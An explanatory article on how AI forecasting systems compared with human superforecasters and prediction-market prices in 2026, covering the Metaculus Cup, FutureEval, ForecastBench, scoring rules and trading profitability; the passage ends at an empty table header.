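# How AI forecasters could affect prediction markets, trading and national security: the debate of 2026

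## What happened in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, and what did people warn of?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that researches a question about the future and answers with a probability. Most of them run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. In September 2026 one of these systems became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in predicting world events. Companies that build AI forecasters were already reporting profits from trading on their predictions, and people were already arguing about what would happen to markets, small investors and governments once accurate forecasts became cheap.

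That argument borrows its vocabulary from psychology and finance, and a few of the terms need explaining first.

### Forecasts, and how to score them

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to a stated event: 0.7, or 70%, for a ceasefire by the end of the year, say. Such a forecast is awkward to grade. If the ceasefire comes, the forecaster leaned the right way, but somebody who gave it 95% did better. If it does not come, the forecaster can fairly reply that things with a 30% chance happen all the time. The usual remedy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

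Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better: 0 means perfect accuracy, and 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer. A forecaster who gives 50% to everything scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a natural baseline to beat. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

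Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 90% to look bold gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as stating 50%. In general, a forecaster who believes q and states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects how uncertain the event is and doesn't depend on the stated forecast. The first term is zero when p equals q.

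Scores like this one made it possible to find out who predicts well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from experts in the 1980s, then waited to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists in Tetlock's 2005 book did barely better than chimps throwing darts. Ten years later, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described a small group of people who did much better, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. The word now means a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts.

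Later comparisons included language models, which at first did badly. *Who is the better forecaster humans or generative AI* (2023), a post on a London School of Economics blog, used Brier scores to compare OpenAI's GPT-4 with a crowd of human forecasters, and the crowd was more accurate. One suggested explanation was that GPT-4 could not keep up with the news, while people could revise their forecasts as events unfolded.

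AI forecasters of 2026 have a way around that problem. The blogger Scott Alexander, who tried one out for his readers, explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that they usually combine a leading general-purpose model with a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through a long research process. The scaffold supplies prompts, tools and advice on when to create subagents, which are further runs of a model that each take on part of the work. Many scaffolds also combine several separate forecasts into one. Using such a system is like using an ordinary chatbot, but slower and more expensive because it does more work before it answers.

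It is still cheap compared with hiring a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks for a question, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a follow-up from November. Specialist startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build most of the strong systems. Alexander estimates that the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these systems.

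### Prediction markets and contract prices

Another way to get a probability is to look up a price on a prediction market, an exchange such as Kalshi or Polymarket where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. In the simplest case, a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. People commonly read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance of the event.

A trader who thinks the true chance is 70% will want to buy at 62 cents. If the trader is right, each contract returns 70 cents on average, a gain of 8 cents before fees. A trader who agrees with the market has nothing to gain from buying or selling, even if the price is accurate. This is the big difference between a forecasting contest, which rewards accuracy, and a market, which rewards traders only for being more accurate than the price.

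According to Alexander, prediction markets grew in 2026 from an obscure hobby into an industry worth billions of dollars.

### How the Cup works

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform, and its Cup is a contest in which nobody buys or sells anything. When Metaculus launched the series, it planned three four-month seasons a year, each with a $5,000 prize pool and an average of four new questions a week on current events, or about seventy a season. The format has barely changed. For the fall 2026 season, which runs from August 28 to January 1, Metaculus (2026) again offers $5,000, plus $2,500 if the site's combined community forecast beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

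Entrants open an account, submit a probability before a question closes, and revise it as news arrives. A leaderboard ranks them by points, which follow Metaculus's own scoring system rather than Brier scores, so higher is better. Metaculus also advises entrants to read the comments and the community's forecasts. This affects how to interpret the results, because an entrant who follows the advice, human or machine, starts from what the crowd has already worked out and tries to improve on it.

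The number of entrants in a Metaculus Cup can be misleading, because most of them skip many of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives figures for how many entrants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions in three earlier seasons: 51 of 551 in summer 2025, 42 of 539 in fall 2025, and 54 of 1,130 in spring 2026.

The same review tracks the bots that Metaculus itself enters, which pair a general model from Google or Anthropic with a news search service. They came 37th, 23rd and 33rd in the three seasons. Each time, the bot ranked the same among all entrants as among those who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so none of the hundreds of casual entrants finished above it.

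### The summer 2026 result

By August 2026, bots had moved to the top of the standings. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), by the forecaster Robert de Neufville, shows the top five on August 20 as follows:

| Rank on August 20 | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
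| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places that day. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now judged that they were close. He discloses that he works with Preseen, whose system came third in the spring Cup. Metaculus's own, simpler bot came 33rd that season.

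The bots kept their lead. On October 3, the Colombian newspaper La República reported that an AI had won one of the world's most important forecasting tournaments for the first time, ahead of 884 other participants (Ibañez Pita 2026, *La IA ahora juega sus cartas en los pronósticos*). Alexander also cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and refers readers to a report The Economist published on September 16.

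The fullest description of the winner comes from a weaker source, Eclibra's *150 часов и 2 000 долларов* ("150 hours and 2,000 dollars", 2026). It says that the bot laertes took first place on September 5, and that its maker, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 of computing on it. It also says that bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. If this is right, at least one bot overtook the leading humans in the final sixteen days, since people had held second and third place in August.

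An AI agent writes Eclibra's articles, so their claims need checking. The winner's name fits the August standings, and the figure of 885 entrants matches La República's count. The 150 hours and the $2,000 are uncorroborated, and it would be unwise to rely on them until Liang or Metaculus confirms them. Eclibra also reports that laertes finished ahead of four venture-backed startups with $15 million between them. If all this is right, one person with a modest budget can match the specialist firms.

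If the summer resembled earlier seasons, only about fifty of the 885 entrants were serious rivals. Beating fifty dedicated forecasters, some of them other companies' AI systems, is still impressive.

Luck is the bigger complication. Two forecasters might answer the same 70 questions, each with a true 70% chance of coming out "yes". One says 70% every time, and the other exaggerates and says 80%. The exaggerator will get the better average Brier score whenever 53 or more of the events happen, which, if the questions are independent, will occur by chance in nearly one season in five. The Cup's points follow a different formula, but luck can affect the results of a season of about seventy questions in a similar way. On August 20 laertes led by 40 points, which is less than one point per question over a season of that length.

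Several bots finishing near the top is stronger evidence of skill than one bot finishing first, because luck is less likely to favor them all. Other tests from the same months also suggest that the best bots and human forecasters are close in skill. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near tie on a different set of questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten of Metaculus's paid Pro forecasters beat the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to separate from chance.

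The Cup also tests only forecasts of whether something will happen. Alexander lists several kinds of question on which nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters do. The first is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Investors and governments constantly ask such questions, and winning the Cup does not show that a system can answer them.

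### The claims and the warnings

The Cup measured accuracy, but the public argument around it is mostly about money and power, and several of the people making that argument have a commercial interest in the subject.

The claim that AI forecasters already affect trading comes from the companies that build them and predates the Cup result. At a prediction market conference in June, Alexander met founders of forecasting startups who described large trading profits, including one who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. FutureSearch claims publicly to be beating the stock market. Anyone who sells forecasts, or raises money to trade on them, benefits when people believe such claims. Alexander, who is a writer and not a founder, believes them, though FutureSearch gave him access to its system so that he could write about it.

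Alexander's July essay also includes an early version of the second claim, that AI may soon dominate prediction markets. He argues that machines overtaking people at forecasting was always going to look like machines making enormous profits on those exchanges. His November essay gives a reason to expect the change to spread quickly. If general models trail the specialized ones by only six months, ChatGPT and Claude will also match top human forecasters by the end of the year, and traders will not need a startup's help to get forecasts that good. Alexander welcomes this and compares the arrival of AI forecasters to winning a lottery, though people who trade on Kalshi as a hobby might not welcome it.

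The next warning is that ordinary investors like that hobbyist will increasingly lose money to better-informed AI forecasters, first on prediction markets and then perhaps in stocks. Before fees, one side's gain on a contract is the other side's loss. Suppose a contract costs 62 cents and an AI forecaster has correctly worked out that the event has only a 50% chance. If the AI sells at that price, the buyer overpays by 12 cents on average. That buyer may well be somebody trading small sums on a phone, with no research tools and no idea who is on the other side.

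Harford points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future as well as to describe it, and he finds it "not wholly reassuring" that the world's most powerful companies would control the most accurate ones. He quotes Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, who says that to be certain where a person will be tomorrow, you have to force the person to be there. Véliz has a small commercial interest in the subject, since her book *Prophecy* is about prediction and power.

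Harford's second worry is that people who rely on machines for forecasts will miss much of the value of forecasting, which comes from doing it. This worry would remain even if the systems proved both accurate and innocent. A scenario exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think systematically about an uncertain future, and someone who just asks a machine skips this. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarized.

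The last warning is that Russia or China might build better forecasting systems than the United States and its allies have. A government that can judge better than its rivals whether a ceasefire will hold or a coalition will fall has more time to prepare, and it could also trade on what it expects. Money would not be much of an obstacle, since a system good enough to win the Cup costs less than a used car if Eclibra's figures for laertes are roughly right.

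## Are AI forecasters now better than the best humans?

AI forecasters are probably not better than the best humans, or not by much. On questions that resolve within a few months, the strongest bots and the strongest people now score so closely that nobody can say with confidence which side is ahead. The best evidence comes from two long-running comparisons, one at Metaculus and one at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how well people and machines predict. The Cup is weaker evidence than either.

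### Why one Cup win proves little

Luck can decide a contest with only a few dozen questions, so the standings change a lot. Alexander noted in July that only two people and two bots from the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer Cup. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to about 40th. Metaculus users at that point gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, so the eventual result surprised the people who follow these contests most closely.

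Bots also have the advantage of monitoring the news constantly, which is separate from luck or judgment. How much this helps their scores depends on how Metaculus calculates them.

According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, an entrant's rank in a tournament depends on the sum of his or her peer scores. A peer score measures how much better a forecast did than everybody else's on the same question:

Peer score = 100 × the average of (ln p − ln r)

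Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, r is the probability another entrant gave to it, and the average runs over all the other entrants. Suppose three people give an event 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their peer scores are 49.0, 5.9 and −54.9. The scores on a question add up to zero, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the others on average. A hard question makes everybody's Brier score worse, but it doesn't lower everybody's peer score, because peer scores depend only on the differences between forecasters.

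Metaculus averages the peer score over the whole time a question is open. A forecast stands until its owner changes it, and the time before an entrant's first forecast counts as zero. Suppose a bot and a person both give a ceasefire a 50% chance on a question open for ten days, and then news breaks that makes the ceasefire almost certain. The bot moves to 95% within minutes, and the person makes the same change two days later. If the ceasefire happens, the bot is about 64 points ahead during those two days, which averages to about 13 points over the full ten. Three questions like that would produce a lead nearly as big as the one laertes had on August 20, even though the bot and the person made the same judgments.

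A spot score removes most of this advantage. It uses the same formula but counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, so a forecaster who updates once, just before that moment, is at no disadvantage to a rival who updates every hour. Fast updating is useful to anyone who wants current forecasts, but it is a different skill from judging the future well.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

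Metaculus uses spot scores in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for bots, and pays ten Pro forecasters to answer some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring season, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions on topics from elections to Tesla's quarterly deliveries. The Pros answered a random third of the questions. They had three days for each one and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them to prevent copying.

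Metaculus picks its ten bots by their results on the questions that the Pros do not answer. This is a sensible precaution. The ten best performers on any set of questions are partly the ten luckiest, and testing them on the same set would count their luck as skill. Metaculus then merges each team's forecasts into one, using the median on yes-or-no questions, and compares the two:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

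Both probabilities are for the outcome that happened, so a negative score means that the Pros did better. These are the average scores per question in the six seasons with a Pro team:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
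| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) | No |

If the Pros gave an outcome a 60% chance and it happened, a score of −20.03 would mean the bots had given it 49%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they had given it 59.8%.

Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in 93.5% of such seasons. Either team could still be several points better, so the result does not prove a tie. A five-point lead is the difference between forecasting 60% and forecasting 57%.

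For the first four seasons the bots showed no clear improvement against the Pros, and then the gap nearly vanished. Better scaffolds explain part of the change. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came second out of 96 in Q2 2025, but by spring 2026 the best of them ranked 18th out of 173. In a review from May, Metaculus found that the top five scaffolded bots of fall 2025 beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Money does not seem to have been decisive, since hobbyists built seven of the spring's top ten bots.

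Although the spring result was nearly a tie, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, according to Metaculus, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.47 on numerical ones, such as the average price of gasoline in April. There were only 27 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so these differences may be noise.

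The numerical questions may also slightly overstate the bots' skill. A bot can submit a detailed probability distribution through Metaculus's software interface, while a person has to make one by clicking on a screen. Some bot makers gained points by putting all the probability on whole numbers, and Metaculus changes a question's format when it discovers this. The interface also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability in the allowed range, which protects careless bots from their worst scores. The gap between the teams is now small enough for these details to matter.

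Humans look somewhat better when forecasters are ranked individually than when they are compared as teams. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and Pros held six of the top ten places. Luck affects individual rankings more than a comparison of two teams, so the fall from nine to four is limited evidence that bots are catching up.

The claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters applies only to a few of the best systems. Most bots are far worse than the Pros. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots from the summer into one team, the team scored −12.08. Pooling usually helps because forecasters' mistakes tend to cancel out, and in spring the small teams of good bots did better than the top bot alone. But beyond about ten members, each addition was a weaker forecaster and the team got worse.

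The experts that FutureEval compares with bots can use AI themselves. Metaculus says that Pros, like other human forecasters, consult language models, and it cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. FutureEval therefore shows how bots compare with experts as they now work, but not how the same experts would do without AI, which is perhaps less useful to know.

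### Parity on ForecastBench

FRI runs a larger and more automated test, ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. About half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The rest are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Dataset questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of history quickly, while market questions more often call for judgment about a one-off event.

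In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It tested the assumption that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. A p-value below 0.05 would normally count against that assumption. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two submissions from xAI had 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

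These figures are consistent with parity but don't prove it. A system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce a p-value of 0.14, because detecting a small difference would take more data. Cassi's p-value of 0.41 is better evidence of parity. Its system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

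This came sooner than most people had expected. In a survey FRI published in February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports these figures and the doubts that came with them. One respondent pointed out that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

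The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the human scores are old. FRI last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. To compare the two groups, FRI has to estimate how hard each set of questions was, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. The published index can also mislead. *The Copier Line*, a critical analysis of ForecastBench, reports that the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months while their underlying score stayed the same, because the scale had changed.

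Good Judgment's main objection in *Not So Fast* is that every claim of parity compares constantly improving machines with a snapshot of people from July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers, and experiments have found that teams of forecasters beat individuals. Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. For example, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup counts as a market question, but a sports database provides much of the answer.

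Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters to governments and companies, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection to ForecastBench is a good one. The objection is much weaker against FutureEval, where the Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same week and can discuss them with each other. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human scores up to date and noted that the Pros had led "by a large margin" every time. At that point Metaculus had not yet published the spring and summer results, in which the margin almost disappeared.

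ForecastBench may favor the humans in one respect. A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier post about the benchmark, pointed out that it compares one AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than any particular member, so a typical superforecaster working alone would presumably do worse than the crowd.

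FRI planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026, which would replace the extrapolation from 2024 with a direct comparison. The results do not seem to be out yet. Good Judgment expects little from the results if the superforecasters work under the same conditions as before.

### Is there a ceiling on forecasting skill?

Bots have caught up quickly, but the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at geopolitical questions such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple software. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet. They say human limitations leave machines a lot of room to do better in chess, but much of the error in forecasting comes from chance in the events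 themselves, and the best people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted.

A forecast's expected Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the event's true chance, q, plus q(1 − q). Better judgment can close that gap, but the expected score can't fall below q(1 − q).

But q depends on what a forecaster can know. Suppose that good human forecasters give 70% to each of a hundred events, and 70 of them happen. The forecasts look perfect. Now suppose that half of the events really had a 95% chance and the other half a 45% chance, and that a better forecaster could have told which were which. That forecaster would score about 0.15 on average instead of 0.21. Kapoor and Narayanan in effect assume that trained people already make most of the distinctions anybody could make in advance.

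Daniel Reeves, who has studied prediction markets, agrees with them. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he describes research in which he and his coauthors compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on football games, baseball games and box office revenue, and found the markets only slightly more accurate. Reeves thinks that most events people care about are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, and that AI will become slightly better than people at forecasting and then stop improving. He considers forecasting an exception, and expects machines to far surpass people at most things.

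Alexander's first reply, in his July essay, was that leading models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale and at that rate would be well past the best humans by the summer of 2027. He admitted that he had thought about Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction for a long time without finding a decisive refutation.

The FutureEval results since then do not help either side much. At 0.9 points a month, the bots should have gained three or four points on the Pros between the spring and summer seasons. They gained about one, but the uncertainty in that change is around seven points in each direction. The result is therefore compatible with steady progress past the human level and also with a ceiling at that level.

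Alexander answers more fully in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and gives about 70–30 odds that AI will become far better at forecasting than top humans. He argues that Reeves chose unusually unpredictable events. Sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch a game with a known result. In Reeves's sports data, the prediction markets beat a guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros on Metaculus, where many questions are about politics, beat it by 0.13. The Pros could not have improved on it by that much if 0.04 were the limit for all forecasting.

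He then estimates where the limit might be, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, the Pros about 35, and perfect foresight 100. For each estimate, he also calculates the probability that the best possible AI would give to an event that will happen but that a market of skilled human forecasters puts at 50%.

| If the best AI can outdo top humans by as much as... | Highest possible score | AI's forecast when the market says 50% |
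|---|---|---|
| prediction markets outdid simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, outdoes ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| perfect chess would outdo human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander acknowledges that these estimates are rough and that he relied partly on AI for the calculations. The chess estimate is the weakest because it assumes that people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess, and Kapoor and Narayanan argue that chess is unusual in this way. The other two estimates assume that the next improvement will be about as large as an earlier one, which is reasonable but uncertain.

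Still, the dispute looks smaller in the table than in the rhetoric. Even on Alexander's most generous assumption, an AI at the limit of what is possible would forecast 62% where skilled humans forecast 50%. Reeves already allows for a machine that is slightly better than people. He and Alexander still disagree about how many percentage points are left to gain, and Alexander expects another year or two of results to settle it.

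### Questions that nobody has tested well

FutureEval and ForecastBench mostly consist of simple questions that resolve soon, but decision-makers often want forecasts on other kinds of questions. FutureEval's spring questions, for example, opened in January at the earliest and had all resolved by the end of May.

Conditional forecasts are hard to grade, because if the condition is never met, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction. Alexander reports in his November essay that about a year earlier, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not quite grasp the concept. The experts he spoke to thought that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. FRI is working on a better test. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts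 to their customers.

Causal questions are even harder. Suppose a forecaster says that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The forecast could be right even if the Democrats would do no damage, because a bad economy in 2026 might both help them win and continue into 2027. To tell whether one event would cause the other, a forecaster has to consider many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to work through, but an AI could do it at moderate expense. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

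Such a study would be difficult to do with real events, since researchers can't rerun history. FRI is instead using *Freeciv*, a free computer game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, play it forward many times, and compare the results with the AI's forecasts. Real countries are harder to predict than simulated ones, but the experiment may at least show how much less accurate an AI is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

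According to Alexander, top human forecasters and top AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, but AI solved one within a few months.

Forecasts of long-range and unprecedented events are the least tested, because the answers take so long to arrive. In July Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system said 7%, Preseen's said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because forecasters who read the same sources and reason the same way can all be wrong together, and nobody will be able to score them until 2040. He also asked about a treaty between the United States and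 China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centers. The systems gave it 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are putting a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty, decided that this was probably not the kind of question AI forecasters are good at, though he conceded that it was "a bad look" to reject their answer the first time he really disliked it.

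## Can AI forecasters beat the market price?

A few of the best AI forecasters may now be slightly more accurate than prediction market prices, but most are less accurate. When researchers have had AI forecasters trade, most have lost money. Some have roughly caught up with superforecasters, but that doesn't help much, because a bot with a superforecaster's judgment has no reason to buy or sell if the price already reflects everything a superforecaster would think of.

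### How a good forecaster can earn nothing

Suppose 100 contracts cost 80 cents each and 80 of them pay out $1. A bot that repeats the price forecasts 80% every time, and its average Brier score is 0.16, much better than the 0.25 it would get for always saying 50%. But if it buys all 100 contracts, it spends $80 and gets $80 back. If it pays a cent per contract in fees, it loses a dollar.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how accuracy and profit are related. (Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.) Take a trader who believes that an event has probability p when the price is q, and who buys 2 × (p − q) contracts, or bets against the event if p is lower than q. Whether or not the event happens:

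Profit = (price's Brier score − trader's Brier score) + (p − q)² − trading costs

The first part depends on whether the trader or the market price was more accurate, and the second on how much the trader disagreed with the price. Both parts are zero for a bot that copies the market price.

A trader can make money without being more accurate than the market price. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, the price is 50 cents and a bot estimates 70%. The bot and the market are equally far off, but the bot pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents. A bot that estimated 90% would be a much worse forecaster than the market but would still make money on average, because it would also buy at 50 cents. In both cases, though, the bot needs some information or judgment that the price does not already reflect.

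A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money by betting badly. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the market gives three outcomes 10%, 89% and 1%, a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both forecasts are far off, but the forecaster's is closer. If the forecaster bets only on the first outcome, where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for each contract, which is worth 5 cents on average. The better bet was against the second outcome, which the market had overpriced by 79 cents.

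### Most entrants on ForecastBench do worse than the market

ForecastBench has the most data on how AI forecasts compare with prices. Each of its market questions comes with a price recorded ten days before forecasts are due, and entrants can use that price however they like. In August 2026, *The Copier Line* compared 423,396 resolved forecasts with the market. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 were less accurate than the market by more than chance could easily explain, and none was more accurate by the same standard.

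That standard allows for the number of entries. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still seem to beat it on an ordinary test. *The Copier Line* therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the results it accepts. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. The limit is 0.05 ÷ 527, or about 0.0001, for the smallest, twice that for the second, and so on. A result counts only if its p-value, or a larger one on the list, is within its own limit.

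The smallest p-value was 0.004, for Cassi's system, and the next was 0.017, for the superforecasters' median forecast. Neither is close to its limit under the correction for multiple comparisons. *The Copier Line* still treats these two as special, because the correction is meant for someone searching 527 entries for a winner, and other people had singled out these two several weeks earlier. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for topping the leaderboard, which is also a way of searching for a winner.

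The superforecasters' lead was fairly large. On the 57 questions that have resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Cassi's lead was about 0.022, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.040.

ForecastBench scores entrants against the market price on the day their forecasts are due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price they saw. *The Copier Line* sometimes describes the two prices as the same. On questions where both are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so a bot that copied the older price would look worse than the market. Some of the 442 may have done little more than copy it.

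It is fairer to ask how many entrants did better than a copier would have done. ForecastBench's leaderboard uses a scale on which always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

After ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty, a bot that copied the older price given in the question would score 70.93. On the public leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries, or about three-quarters, scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

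An entrant that beats these prices still might not be able to make money from it, because some of the prices come from Metaculus, where nobody trades, and some from Manifold, where people bet with play money.

### What happens when models cannot see the price

ForecastBench also runs its baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. According to *The Copier Line*, the models' median score without the price was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Their median score with the price was 68.1, slightly worse than copying the price, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on the whole.

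These baseline models lack the tools and scaffolds that the strongest entrants use, so the comparison doesn't show how well Cassi's system would forecast without the market price. Nobody has published a similar test of that system.

Copying is hard to prove from the outside. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given (a perfect correlation is 1). A good independent forecaster's numbers would also tend to resemble a good market's, but probably not that closely. Using the price is fair, since the superforecasters had it too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But when a forecaster uses the price, a high score on market questions can come mostly from the market's accuracy.

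### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster with the market and with superforecasters at predicting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. It tested the AI on past meetings from November 2024 onward, with controls to stop it from using information from after each meeting. Good Judgment, whose superforecasters were used in the comparison, reports that the AI matched the market but did not beat it. Harford, who writes for the Financial Times, reports the same result.

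The AI's explanations suggest that it matched the market's accuracy because it relied on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. A forecaster that starts from the market's probability and changes it only a little will usually be about as accurate as the market.

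The superforecasters did better. They were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024–2025, according to an article by the newspaper's data journalist Joel Suss that Good Judgment summarizes in *Superforecasters continue to beat the market*. Before the Fed cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90.

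But beating the market on Fed decisions is not worth much, because the market is usually right about them. In a study reported in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026), Kalshi had a perfect record on these decisions and beat professional forecasters. A trader who paid 92 cents for a contract on the September cut would have made 8 cents before fees. A surprise would have cost the whole 92 cents, more than the trader could make from eleven such wins. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the Financial Times had only about a dozen decisions to study. That is too few to show whether a forecaster who says 100% is better than the market or has not yet faced a surprise.

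### When researchers let language models trade

Founders' stories of huge profits, like those Alexander heard in June, are hard to interpret because people whose bots lost money seldom talk about it. Researchers' trials are more useful because they also report the losses.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which places imaginary bets based on models' forecasts. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models real money and let them trade on their own. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed old trading records from Kalshi and simulated the fees. Gu and colleagues ran a large simulation and a small trial with real money.

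| Trial | Money | Period and size | Costs included | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
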